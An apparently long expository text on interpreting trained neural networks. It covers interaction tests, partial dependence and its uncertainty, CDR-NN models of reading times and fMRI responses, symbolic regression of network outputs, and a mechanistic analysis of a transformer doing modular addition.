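A straight line has a second difference of 0 everywhere. With x2 fixed at 1 and a step of h = 1, the minimum has a second difference in x1 of 4 − 8 + 0 = −4 at x1 = 1, where the curve stops rising, and 4 − 8 + 4 = 0 at x1 = 3. The product has a second difference of 0 at every x1, so it is linear in x1. It is not additive, though, so an investigator has to test for linearity and additivity separately.

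Another comparison, f(2z) − f(z), distinguishes logarithmic effects from linear ones. This difference is the same for every z if the effect is logarithmic, but it doubles whenever z doubles if the effect is linear.

The investigator should choose a step large enough to matter in practice, such as half a millimole per litre for potassium. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so a tiny step nearly always gives a second difference of 0, even if the network closely follows a smooth curve. Second derivatives fail for the same reason, and *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) notes that typical ReLU networks don't permit the mixed derivatives that some interaction tests need.

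If the curve is flat up to some threshold and higher beyond it, repeated halving locates the threshold quickly. The investigator queries the midpoint of the range, checks whether the output has risen above its flat value, and keeps the half that must contain the threshold. Six queries narrow a range of 4 millimoles per litre to about 0.06. This works only if there is a single threshold, beyond which the output never returns to its flat value.

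### Measuring interactions across many inputs

Two features can interact even if their contrast at one input is 0. For the function x1·x2·x3, the contrast between x1 and x2 is 0 whenever x3 is 0. Investigators therefore average the absolute values of the contrasts over many inputs, so that positive and negative contrasts can't cancel.

Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, applied this measure to networks trained on a known function with ten features:

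10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

Only x1 and x2 interact in the target function, and the last five features have no effect. This pair accounted for 31.0% of the total interaction strength over all 45 pairs in ordinary networks, and 60.7% in networks with units that multiply their inputs. The contrasts are exact for each network, so the remaining strength comes from interactions that the networks learned but the function lacks. These were mostly small, and in the ordinary networks the other 44 pairs averaged about 1.6% each. Because a network will almost always contain some interaction, it is more useful to ask how large an interaction is than whether one exists.

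An older measure, the H-statistic from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate curves. After shifting each function so that its average is zero, the formula is

H² = Σᵢ [ PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂ ]² / Σᵢ PD₁₂²

Each sum runs over the cases. The result is the share of the variation in the joint function that an additive function leaves unexplained. When neither feature matters, both sums are close to zero, which makes their ratio unreliable. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns that H can be high in this situation. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) gives an example with the same kind of ten-feature function and a model based on decision trees. H missed the pair x1 and x2 and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. The average absolute contrast avoids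 this problem because it involves no division.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction and no significance test that works for every model. Neither measure describes the interaction's shape, which only further queries or a plot of both features can show.

Groups of three or more features need a more selective search. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) points out that three features can interact jointly only if every pair among them interacts. An investigator can therefore test the pairs first and then only the triples whose pairs all interact, provided the pair tests covered enough values of the third feature.

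### What a finite number of queries can miss

A network returns an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's actual value on its response curve to show where the network is extrapolating. They trained a small neural network to predict tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The average predicted score rose steadily with pH, but for many wines with little alcohol, the score fell and then rose again. No marks lay on the rising part of those curves, so that rise was an extrapolation.

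An auditor may still need the extrapolated output, but someone who wants to learn about wine should ignore that part of the curve. The interaction contrast can have the same problem. If (2, 0) and (0, 1) are unlike any real case, the investigator can choose four points closer together in a region that contains data.

Queries can also miss a narrow feature that lies between grid points. Suppose the slope is never steeper than L and the grid points are h apart. Every input is within h/2 of a grid point, so estimating its output from the nearest one gives an error of at most L·h/2. For potassium levels from 3 to 7 in steps of 0.5, with a slope of at most 10 percentage points per unit, the error could reach 2.5 percentage points. A peak of that height could lie between two grid points with equal outputs, and the plot would show a flat line between them. Limiting the error to 0.5 percentage points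 requires steps of 0.1, which takes 41 queries.

This guarantee depends on the value of L, which the investigator can't determine from the grid outputs. The investigator can calculate an upper limit on L from the network's weights, but for deep networks this limit is usually far above the steepest actual slope, so the required grid may be too fine to be practical. Without such a limit, a smooth plot is good evidence about broad trends but doesn't do much to rule out a narrow jump.

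A full grid soon needs too many queries as features are added. With ten levels per feature, six features need a million queries and twelve need a trillion. At 100,000 queries per second, the smaller grid takes 10 seconds and the larger one about 116 days. Narrow questions need far fewer queries. To calculate the contrast for every pair of six features at one input and one reference point, the investigator needs 22 queries: one for the original input, 6 with one feature changed and 15 with two changed.

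### Questions nobody thought to ask

The procedure depends on the investigator's list of candidates. In some fields the list comes from theory, as in the dispute over whether reading time depends on a word's probability or on the logarithm of that probability. In others it may be little more than a guess. Critics can fairly object that a targeted question reveals nothing about a feature or form that nobody considered.

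The objection is weaker for forms than for features. If every candidate fails, the investigator learns that the list was incomplete. If a wrong candidate passes the chosen queries, the investigator may still find the error by comparing the candidate with the network on many real inputs, without having to guess what the error looks like.

Goldstein and colleagues designed a test of additivity on this principle. The investigator fits an additive model to the data, generates 19 artificial datasets from it with realistic noise, and trains a new model on each. A viewer then sees the 19 resulting plots of response curves mixed with the real one and has to find the plot that looks different. If the feature's true effect is additive, the viewer picks the real plot only one time in 20. The real plot was easy to find in the depression data but easy to confuse with another in the wine data, where the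 curves gave only modest evidence of an interaction between pH and the other features.

It is harder to deal with a feature that nobody thinks to query. Defenders of attributions reply that a heatmap can suggest where to look, as one did with the copyright tags in the horse photographs. Editing the pictures, which is a targeted query, then confirmed that the classifier relied on the tags.

This is a good use of attributions, but they are unreliable as a search tool. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, they were ineffective at revealing unknown planted cues. The Shapley values are also the same for all three example functions, so they give no reason to look for an interaction.

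How useful attributions are for choosing what to examine depends mainly on the number of features. With 20 features, an investigator can plot every response curve and use 211 queries to calculate all 190 pair contrasts at one input, so they have little need for attributions. An image may have 100,000 pixels, and changing one pixel rarely has a visible effect. An LRP heatmap takes little compute and can suggest a question to test, so it is worth having for images even if its suggestions are often unhelpful.

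### Retrained networks

A response curve shows exactly how one network responds at the queried points. That is enough for a question about a deployed network, but it may not answer a question about patients or students, because another equally accurate network might have given a different curve.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, propose training the model about 15 times on different samples of the data and averaging the curves. The spread of the curves at each value gives a confidence interval. However, the samples overlap, so the curves resemble each other more than curves from independent datasets would. To correct for this, Molnar and colleagues estimate the variance of the average as

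(1/m + n₂/n₁) · s²

where m is the number of trained models, s² is the variance between their curves, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases for training and for calculating the curve. With 15 models and 63.2% of the data for training, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

In simulations with linear models, decision trees and random forests, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time without the correction, and 80% to 98% of the time with it. The "right value" here is the average curve that the training procedure would produce, which may differ from the true relation. If every retrained model makes the same mistake, the interval will be narrow but miss the true relation. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that this bias is difficult to test for.

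In their example with data on 918 people, a single model's curve for the risk of heart disease rose with age but had a small bump in middle age. The bump was smoother in the average over 15 models, so part of it was due to chance in training. A researcher with only the first curve might have looked for a medical explanation for the bump.

The sample used to calculate a curve also adds error. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the model's. For partial dependence, the variance from sampling is inversely proportional to the number of cases. If the feature has no interactions, sampling affects the height of the curve but not its shape, because all the individual curves are parallel. ALE is more sensitive to sample size because each interval uses only the cases that fall within it.

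Heiß and colleagues also address a dispute over whether to calculate curves from training data or unseen data. In their simulations, the bias from using training data was negligible and the larger sample usually mattered more, although unseen data is safer in theory. Cross-validation, which trains several models and calculates each one's curve from the cases left out of its training, reduced the variation between models, especially when they overfitted.

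### From the network's curve to the world

Even a precise average curve answers a scientific question only if it estimates the right quantity. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that what it estimates depends partly on the loss the network was trained to minimize. A network that minimizes squared error approximates the average outcome for each input, while one that minimizes absolute error approximates the median. Two accurate networks trained with different losses could therefore have differently shaped curves.

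The study of Portuguese students also shows why the shape is worth estimating. In a linear model, each extra point in Portuguese went with 0.77 more points in mathematics across all grades. A neural network that used all the available features reduced the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, and its curve was steep only in the middle of the range. Most of the uncertainty at the two ends came from differences between trained models, so more queries to a single network would not have reduced it much, though more data on students with very low or very high grades might.

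Freiesleben and colleagues drew this curve by averaging the network's predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades. Apley considers this approach of little use for finding a feature's own effect. Both positions are reasonable, because the curves serve different purposes. If we know only a student's Portuguese grade, the average over similar students is the best estimate of their mathematics grade. It includes the influence of everything that tends to accompany a good Portuguese grade, such as the parents' education. To isolate the Portuguese grade's own effect, we have to hold the other features fixed, as ALE does over short distances.

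Partial dependence can estimate the causal effect of improving students' Portuguese if the network accurately predicts the average outcome and the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion. Roughly, this means that those features account for every common cause of the two grades and include nothing that the Portuguese grade affects. Querying the network can't show whether they do, because that depends on how the students' grades came about.

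## Building a network whose response shape can be tested against data

Researchers who train a network for scientific purposes can design it so that its response curves are easy to read and test. Shain and Schuler did this with the continuous-time deconvolutional regressive neural network (CDR-NN), which relates reading times or brain activity to the words a person reads or hears. To test whether an effect is curved, they train a second version that can represent only a straight line and compare the two on new data.

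### The unknown response

The brain is still responding to one word when the next ones arrive. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Its signal peaks about 5 seconds after a word and lasts 20 to 30 seconds, so each scan mixes the responses to many words. In reading, most of a word's effects fade within about a second, which is still long enough to affect the time spent on the next word.

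Shain and Schuler wanted to recover the impulse response, which describes how a single word's effect on the measurement depends on the word's properties and the time since it appeared. The responses to different words overlap, and separating them is called deconvolution.

A CDR-NN does not need several assumptions that standard regression methods use to simplify the problem. Many of these methods count delays in words instead of seconds, so they treat the previous word the same whether it came 100 or 1,000 milliseconds earlier. They may also assume that effects are linear, that the response stays the same throughout the experiment, and that the spread of measurements around the prediction is constant.

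### How the network works

Suppose word n has properties xₙ, such as its frequency, and begins at time tₙ. The prediction for a measurement at time τ is

s(τ) = s₀ + Σₙ g(xₙ, tₙ, τ − tₙ)

Here s₀ is a constant and g is the contribution of one word. The output s contains the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the measurement. Because g takes the delay τ − tₙ in seconds as an input, it can describe a smooth response over time. It also takes the word's onset time, so the response can change during the experiment.

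The function g first uses a small neural network to calculate a weight for each property and one for the mere occurrence of a word. It then multiplies each property x by its weight w and adds up the results, so each property contributes w·x.

If x is also an input to the small network, w can depend on x and the effect can curve. For example, w = x gives an effect of x². If the researcher removes x from the network's inputs but keeps the multiplication, w can no longer depend on x, so the effect must be a straight line. Using each property both as an input and as a multiplier lets the researcher switch off curvature for one property and leave everything else unchanged.

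These networks are small. One that Shain and Schuler trained on eye-tracking data had 3,484 adjustable parameters and took a few hours to train.

### Why the contributions have to add up

If a researcher changes only one word in a story, every other term in the sum stays the same, so the prediction changes by the new value of g minus the old one, whatever the other words are. Evaluating g over a range of properties and delays therefore fully describes how a word affects the model's prediction.

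An ordinary recurrent network doesn't give each word a fixed response curve that can be tested against data. It reads the words in order and updates an internal state, so a word's effect depends on the state that earlier words produced. A transformer also combines words nonlinearly. If such a network computed 2·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 belong to two successive words, no single curve could describe the first word's effect, and an average over many contexts could hide how much that effect varies.

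The restriction applies only to interactions between different words, because properties of the same word can still interact inside g. Context can also enter through a word's properties, since its predictability depends on the words before it. But if the brain's response levels off when several difficult words arrive close together, a sum of separate contributions can't represent that.

Shain and Schuler (2022) relaxed the restriction by adding a recurrent component in *A Deep Learning Approach to Analyzing Continuous-Time Systems*, an earlier version of the paper. To draw a curve, they held the component's internal state at an average value from training. The curves and prediction accuracy were similar to those of the simpler model, which suggests that adding up separate contributions did little harm on these datasets.

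### Drawing a shape and testing it

The researcher first queries the trained network by taking a reference word whose properties all have their average values, changing one property and recording how the prediction changes. Repeating this for many values and delays produces a surface, and a slice through the surface at one delay is a response curve. Shain and Schuler advise against using zero as the reference, because a word with a value of zero may never occur in the data.

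The second step is to test whether the data support the shape. Shain and Schuler train networks on half of the data, use a quarter to develop the model and reserve the last quarter for tests. They train ten networks without a constraint and ten that can't represent the shape. They use ten of each because networks trained from different random starting points differ in accuracy. The score is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a network gave more probability to the measurements that occurred.

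To check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, they shuffle the 20 scores for each held-out measurement into two random groups of ten and recalculate the overall difference between the groups. They do this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, and the smallest value they can report is 0.0001.

They demonstrated the method on brain scans of 78 people listening to recorded stories. The scans recorded activity in six language regions in the left half of the brain every two seconds. The model used sound power, word frequency and word predictability as inputs. Both word inputs are surprisals, −log p. For frequency, p is the word's overall probability in a large collection of text, and for predictability it is the word's probability given the previous four words.

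| Question | Constraint on the comparison networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property have an effect? | Remove the property | Yes for frequency (p < 0.0001) and predictability (p = 0.017), but not for sound power |
| Is the effect curved? | Remove the property from the small network's inputs but keep the multiplication | Yes for frequency and predictability (both p < 0.0001) |
| Do frequency and predictability interact? | Use two small networks, each without one of the two properties | Not significant |
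| Does the property affect the standard deviation? | Use separate networks for the mean and the standard deviation, and remove the property from the second | Yes for predictability (p < 0.0001), but not for frequency |
| Does the effect change during the story? | Remove the onset time from the network for that property | Yes for predictability (p = 0.0003), but not significantly for frequency (p = 0.060) |

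The curve for frequency was U-shaped, with more activity for very common and very rare words than for words of average frequency. The curve for predictability was shallow for predictable words and steep for surprising ones. Less predictable words also reduced the standard deviation, and their effect on the mean grew towards the end of the story.

Predictability had the largest estimated effect but a higher p-value than frequency in the first test. The size of a curve therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is.

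### An interaction that did not generalize

The fitted surface showed an interaction between frequency and predictability. Among predictable words, rarer ones produced more activity, but among surprising words, rarer ones produced less. An interaction contrast calculated from these networks would have been clearly nonzero, and it would have described the networks correctly.

However, networks that could represent the interaction didn't predict the held-out scans significantly better than networks that couldn't. A flexible network can fit patterns that are specific to its training data, and these patterns appear in its response curves. Querying the network more wouldn't expose the problem, and averaging the curves of several networks trained on the same data may not either.

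Shain and Schuler say only that the data do not support an interaction between frequency and predictability, and note that several earlier studies also failed to find one. The test might have missed a small interaction, so the result doesn't prove that the brain treats the two separately. *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* examines the same two properties in reading, with CDR-NNs that let them affect the typical reading time and the spread and skewness of reading times.

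### A significant result that came from an assumption

Shain and Schuler then repeated the interaction test with networks that had to use the same standard deviation for every measurement. The interaction became significant (p < 0.0001), although the data and the question were the same.

They don't explain exactly how this happened, but the formula for the score suggests one possibility. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood of a measurement y is

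−log σ − (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

If a more flexible network reduces the error in its mean from 2 to 1, the score rises by 1.5 when σ is 1 but by only 0.375 when σ is 2. A model with a constant σ overstates the value of these improvements where the measurements are noisy and understates it where they are precise. An interaction can then improve the total score by helping at the noisy points, even if it would add nothing to a model with the right standard deviations.

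Held-out data don't prevent this error. Both groups of networks shared the wrong assumption, so the test could only show which group predicted better. Similarly, frequency had no significant effect on the standard deviation in the full model, but it did (p < 0.0001) when the networks had to use straight-line effects. A test of one shape therefore depends on what the model assumes about everything else, including parts of the response the researcher isn't studying.

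This is a good reason to start with a flexible model and add only the constraint under test. Doing so doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even a CDR-NN makes some assumptions, such as that the effects of words add up and that the distribution is normal.

### What an attribution would have returned

An attribution would explain the prediction for one scan. If 60 words came early enough before the scan to affect the prediction, and each word had three properties, the attribution would be a list of 180 numbers. For example, the number for the surprisal of a word heard five seconds before the scan might be 0.1, meaning that the word's surprisal raised the predicted signal by 0.1 compared with average surprisal.

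This network adds up the words' contributions, so Shapley values would divide its prediction among the words without ambiguity, and the three values for each word would sum to that word's contribution minus that of a baseline word at the same time. But the values would not show any interaction between frequency and predictability within a word.

Attributions for one scan wouldn't show the U-shaped effect of frequency either. A common word and a rare word could both get positive numbers, but these wouldn't show that words of intermediate frequency have a smaller effect. Plotting the numbers for thousands of words against frequency and delay could suggest the shape, as such plots do for other models. An attribution for the mean also wouldn't explain the standard deviation, which is a separate output.

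Even perfect attributions would describe only the trained networks. They would assign part of the predicted signal to the interaction that didn't generalize, and only a comparison with a second model would show that the held-out data didn't support that interaction.

### Limits of the method

In simulations where the true responses were known, Shain and Schuler found that CDR-NNs recovered them well, and that networks trained from different random starting points gave almost identical curves. The estimates were less accurate when the data were very noisy or when every pair of properties had a correlation of 0.9. Correlation matters for language because common words also tend to be predictable.

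CDR-NNs predicted real data better than four established types of regression in every comparison, and all but two of the differences were significant. The datasets included eye movements from 10 newspaper readers (340,840 recorded events) and button presses from 181 readers (1,013,290 events). The regression that came closest also lets the standard deviation vary, so much of the advantage probably comes from dropping the assumption of constant variance.

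The method usually needs more data and computing than ordinary regression. The amount of data a test requires is also hard to work out in advance, because it depends on the shapes of all the effects as well as their sizes. Researchers have to estimate it by simulating many datasets and training many networks on each.

The user also makes many design choices, such as the number of layers and how strongly to penalize large weights, and any of them can change the curves. Shain and Schuler found that their curves were stable across a range of settings. They recommend trusting the design that predicts held-out data better when two designs give different curves. This is sensible, but a design can predict slightly better overall and still get a particular curve wrong.

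The most important limit is that the curve describes the measurement, which may distort the underlying mental activity. Blood oxygen doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to brain cell activity. If it rises faster at high levels of activity, a straight-line effect of surprisal on the cells would produce an upward bend like the one in the fMRI data. Shain and Schuler therefore warn against using that bend to settle how the effort of understanding a word depends on its predictability.

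The U-shaped effect of frequency is harder to dismiss in this way. There is evidence that blood oxygen always rises when brain activity does, even if not in proportion. Such a distortion can make a straight line curve, but it can't turn a steady rise into a fall followed by a rise. The U shape could still have another cause, such as a property of common words that the model left out.

### Is reading time linear in surprisal?

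The largest test of CDR-NNs so far has been in the dispute over how predictability affects reading time. A logarithmic effect of probability is the same as a linear effect of surprisal.

The competing shapes come from different theories of reading. In one, readers partly process likely words in advance, which saves time in proportion to the word's probability. *Prediction in reading* explains that differences in probability between very unlikely words should then barely affect reading time, because readers didn't prepare for any of them. In another theory, comprehension is the continual updating of probabilities over possible interpretations. The size of the update equals the word's surprisal, so reading time should rise linearly with surprisal.

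A third group of theories predicts that reading time rises faster than linearly with surprisal. *The Plausibility of Sampling as an Algorithmic Theory of Sentence Processing* derives this from the idea that readers find interpretations by sampling. In the simplest version, a reader draws random guesses until one fits the word. A word with probability p then takes 1/p guesses on average, and that average doubles each time the probability halves.

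*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* tested these shapes on six datasets with more than 2.2 million measurements, using surprisal from five language models. Some networks could learn any curve, while others had to make the effect linear in probability or in a fixed power of surprisal. The table shows how much the shapes differ when a word's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, which doubles its surprisal.

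| Assumed shape of the effect | Increase in the extra reading time, compared with a fully predictable word |
|---|---|
| Linear in probability | 1% |
| Surprisal to the power 1/2 | 41% |
| Surprisal to the power 3/4 | 68% |
| Surprisal | 100% |
| Surprisal to the power 4/3 | 152% |
| Surprisal squared | 300% |

Across all datasets and language models, networks with an effect linear in probability predicted held-out reading times worse than all the surprisal-based networks. Plain surprisal did significantly better than surprisal raised to any other power, and the networks that could learn any curve did no better than plain surprisal. The networks also tended to learn a logarithmic effect when their input was probability instead of surprisal, so the choice of input scale probably didn't cause the result.

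This is strong evidence against an effect linear in probability. The evidence against a slightly curved effect of surprisal is weaker, because powers near 1 predicted almost equally well and the best one varied. A power of 4/3 did better than plain surprisal on Natural Stories, a large dataset in which people pressed a button to see each word. The fMRI participants heard the same stories, so the texts may have contributed to the upward bend in both datasets.

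The shape also depended on which language model supplied the surprisal. A power of 4/3 did better with GPT-J, and a power of 2 did better with GPT-3. GPT-2, which is older and much smaller, predicted reading times best overall, and its surprisals showed no such advantage for a curve. The curve with GPT-3 may arise because its training data included the test passages. Its estimates of how surprising the rarest words are to people would then be too low, and a straight-line relationship would appear to curve upwards when plotted against them.

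Critics had objected to using language models to estimate word probabilities. Brothers and Kuperberg, who found an effect linear in probability, instead asked people to guess the next word and used the share who guessed it. This measures people's expectations directly, but distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from 0.0001 takes an enormous number of guesses, and the theories differ most in that range. *Large-scale evidence* reanalysed their data with GPT-2's estimates and found that a logarithmic effect fitted better. Results from the one dataset with human guesses for every word also favoured a roughly logarithmic effect.

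The dispute had narrowed by 2026 but was not over. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* describes reading time as approximately linear in surprisal across many datasets, and *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) relies on this to convert each unit of surprisal into milliseconds of reading time. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) still lists studies that favour each shape, and one that found the shape depends on the language model.

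Even if the relation between surprisal and reading time is a straight line, its slope can vary. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* found that surprisal had a smaller effect on reading time when participants did a second, demanding task as they read. An estimate of how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds therefore applies only under particular reading conditions.

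The line may also fail for unusual sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) fits a straight line to reading times for ordinary sentences and uses it to predict the delay in garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers misinterpret at first. If surprisal explained all the difficulty, the same line should work for both. When it doesn't, the cause could be a relation that isn't linear, a source of difficulty other than surprisal, or a language model that underestimates how surprising the sentence is to people. Fitting a better curve to the ordinary sentences can't distinguish these explanations.

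## Recovering an explicit formula from a trained network

Theories supplied candidate shapes for reading time. When no theory does so, a computer can search a large space of formulas for one that reproduces a network's outputs. That formula doesn't show how the network calculates them. To find that out, investigators have to describe the network's internal activity and test the description by changing that activity.

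### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The investigator doesn't list candidate formulas, only building blocks: variables, constants and operations such as addition or sine. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, apply it to trained networks using a search program called PySR. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network, or one component of it, on many inputs and record the outputs.
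2. Create several separate populations of formulas.
3. Compare a few randomly chosen formulas from one population. The one with the best balance of accuracy and shortness usually wins.
4. Copy the winner and alter the copy, either by changing, adding or removing an operation or by swapping parts with another good formula.
5. After many rounds, simplify the formulas, adjust their constants and move some of them between populations.
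6. Throughout, keep a list of the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

Complexity is the number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. The three example functions, x1 + 2·x2, 2·x1·x2 and 4·min(x1, x2), each have a complexity of 5 if the minimum counts as one operation. But the default operations in Tan and colleagues' software are addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential, which can't express the minimum exactly. With those defaults, the search would return longer and longer approximations of the third function, so choosing the operations means making a hypothesis about what the formula contains.

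To choose one formula from the final list, PySR gives each a score:

score = −log(error / error of the previous formula) / (increase in complexity)

Suppose three formulas have complexities of 3, 5 and 9 and errors of 1, 0.01 and 0.008. The second formula scores log(100)/2, or about 2.3, and the third scores log(1.25)/4, or about 0.06, so PySR selects the second. The score is highest for the formula with the largest improvement in accuracy per added unit of complexity, which isn't necessarily the correct formula.

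Tan and colleagues' study of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, shows the difference. They fitted formulas to its answers when it added or multiplied three-digit numbers, converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counted the ones in a string of digits. The correct formula was on the list for every task except counting, but PySR always selected a different one. For multiplication, it selected

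x1·x2 + x2 / (1.66 − 31.3·sin(x1))

For 500 × 500, the extra term adds about 31 to the correct answer of 250,000. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. The model does make errors, but a sine that repeats every 6.28 units has no obvious connection to decimal digits. The term may fit only the errors in this sample. Comparing its predictions with the model's answers to new problems would test this.

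The search becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. One remedy is to fit a separate formula to each component of the network. Tan and colleagues trained networks on moving particles, with one component to calculate the force between each pair and another to turn the total force into motion. If each component has N candidate formulas, fitting them separately means checking 2N candidates instead of N² combinations. Tan and colleagues recovered the correct force law in all four systems they tried, including springs and electric charges. An earlier method fits one expression to each layer of a network (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*).

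Another remedy is to look for structure before searching for a formula. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) fits a network to the data and uses the network's derivatives to detect whether the function splits into a sum or a product of simpler ones. In 2·x1·x2, for example, the slope in x1 depends on x2, but the slope of the output's logarithm in x1 doesn't, which shows that the function is a product. The search can then handle each part separately.

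### Formulas that hold only on the sample

Suppose x2 is smaller than x1 at every sampled input. Then 4·min(x1, x2) equals 4·x2 at all of them, and the search returns 4·x2, which fits the samples exactly. At (1, 2), this formula gives 8 and the network gives 4. More samples from the same region wouldn't expose the mistake, so the investigator has to test the formula on inputs from the other regions where they intend to use it.

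Getting different formulas from different samples is another warning sign. Tan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues examined transformers that accurately predicted the motion of planets. Symbolic regression on the predictions gave different force laws for different samples and didn't recover Newton's law of gravitation. A reader who saw only one of these formulas could have mistaken it for the law the network had learned.

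A formula can also predict a system's behavior better than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one simulated trajectory of the chaotic Lorenz system, then replaced its central component with formulas. The original network did best on the training trajectory, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new ones. The formulas are therefore more useful for forecasting, but they don't explain what the original network does on new trajectories.

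### Matching gradients to interpret a classifier

Classifiers pose a further difficulty because different scores can produce the same decisions. Suppose a network learns to accept points where x1² + 2·x2² is above 1. Its score can be that quantity, its cube or any other increasing function of it, as long as the threshold changes to match. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) therefore writes the score as f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is the quantity that determines the decision and φ is an unknown outer function. Even if g is simple, φ may have no short formula, so fitting a formula to f can fail.

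Wetzel's solution uses the chain rule:

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

At each point, φ′(g(x)) is a number that multiplies the slopes for all the inputs. If φ is increasing, this number changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of φ. For example, at (2, 1) the product 2·x1·x2 has a gradient of (2, 4) and its square has a gradient of (16, 32). After division, both are about (0.45, 0.89).

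The method removes the network's final step, which converts the score into a probability, and calculates the gradient of the score at each data point. It leaves out points where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, because they carry little gradient information. Symbolic regression then searches for a formula whose gradients have the same directions as the network's.

Wetzel tested the method on six decision rules with two to six inputs and 10,000 points each. It recovered the exact form in four cases, including x1² + sin(x2 + x3), though some constants had small errors. Fitting a formula directly to the labels recovered only three of the six.

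The other two results were approximations. In one, the true rule was x1² + 3·x1·x2 + 2·x2² > 5, and the method found a linear function that, when squared and rescaled, gives x1² + 2.81·x1·x2 + 1.97·x2². For positive inputs, the true quadratic's slope in x2 is between 1.33 and 1.5 times its slope in x1, so a linear function with a constant ratio of 1.40 has nearly the right gradient direction.

The second true rule was A/B > 1, where A is x1·x2 and B is (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)². The method found A − B instead of A/B. Because B is positive, A/B is above 1 exactly when A − B is above 0, so both formulas give the same decisions. Their gradients also have the same direction on the boundary, but not away from it, so the formulas aren't interchangeable for studying how the score behaves far from the boundary.

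A seventh experiment shows why fitting a formula to the data doesn't explain the network. In one class, x1·x2 and x3·x4 were both above 1, and in the other they were both below 1, so either product alone was enough to classify every point. A formula fitted to the labels used only x1·x2. The gradients showed that the network relied on x1·x2 + x3·x4, and the network's score correlated strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product alone.

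Gradient matching also discards information. It can't recover the threshold, because adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, but this single number is easy to fit afterwards. It can't determine the shape of a function of one input, because the gradients of all increasing functions of that input point in the same direction. It also can't distinguish a product from a sum of logarithms, since log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2 and the logarithm could be part of φ. It therefore can't determine whether two features interact in their effect on the score.

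### Networks that convert into formulas

One can also convert a network's weights into a polynomial without a search. *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) replaces each unit's nonlinear function with a Taylor polynomial around zero, then combines the results layer by layer into a polynomial in the original inputs. The coefficient on x1·x2 directly measures the interaction between x1 and x2.

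The expansion is accurate only near zero, so the method needs limits on the weights during training. For example, the third-order expansion of tanh(u) is u − u³/3. At u = 0.5 this gives 0.458, close to the true 0.462, but at u = 2 it gives −0.67 instead of 0.96. The number of coefficients also grows quickly. With 10 inputs and terms up to the third order, the polynomial has 286.

Some recent designs make the network itself a formula. *MorphingNet* (2026) uses units whose shape changes during training, for example from an exponential into a damped wave. The trained network is an exact but long formula, so a further step shortens it while keeping the error within a fixed limit. In one case, this reduced a formula with 519 constants to 0.796·exp(z2)·sin(z1), where z1 and z2 are intermediate quantities. *SMILE* (2026) removes connections one at a time as long as accuracy stays high, refits the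 remaining constants and rounds them to simple values such as integers or π. These methods suit a scientist who can train a new network, but they don't help an auditor explain an existing one.

### A network that adds by rotating

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), researchers who study how a network computes its answers usually repeat three steps: they divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, often by intervening in the network.

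A well-known example is modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and it learned to answer almost all the remaining pairs correctly. They already knew which function it computed and wanted to know how.

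They found the hypothesis by looking for patterns in the network. When they plotted the activity of internal units for every pair of inputs, they saw regular waves. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the lists of numbers the network uses to represent its inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six.

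Waves suggest rotation. A number a can correspond to an angle w·a on a circle, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network represents each input by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single frequency, the cosine for some wrong answer would be 0.998, almost as high as for the correct one. With five, the cosines reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

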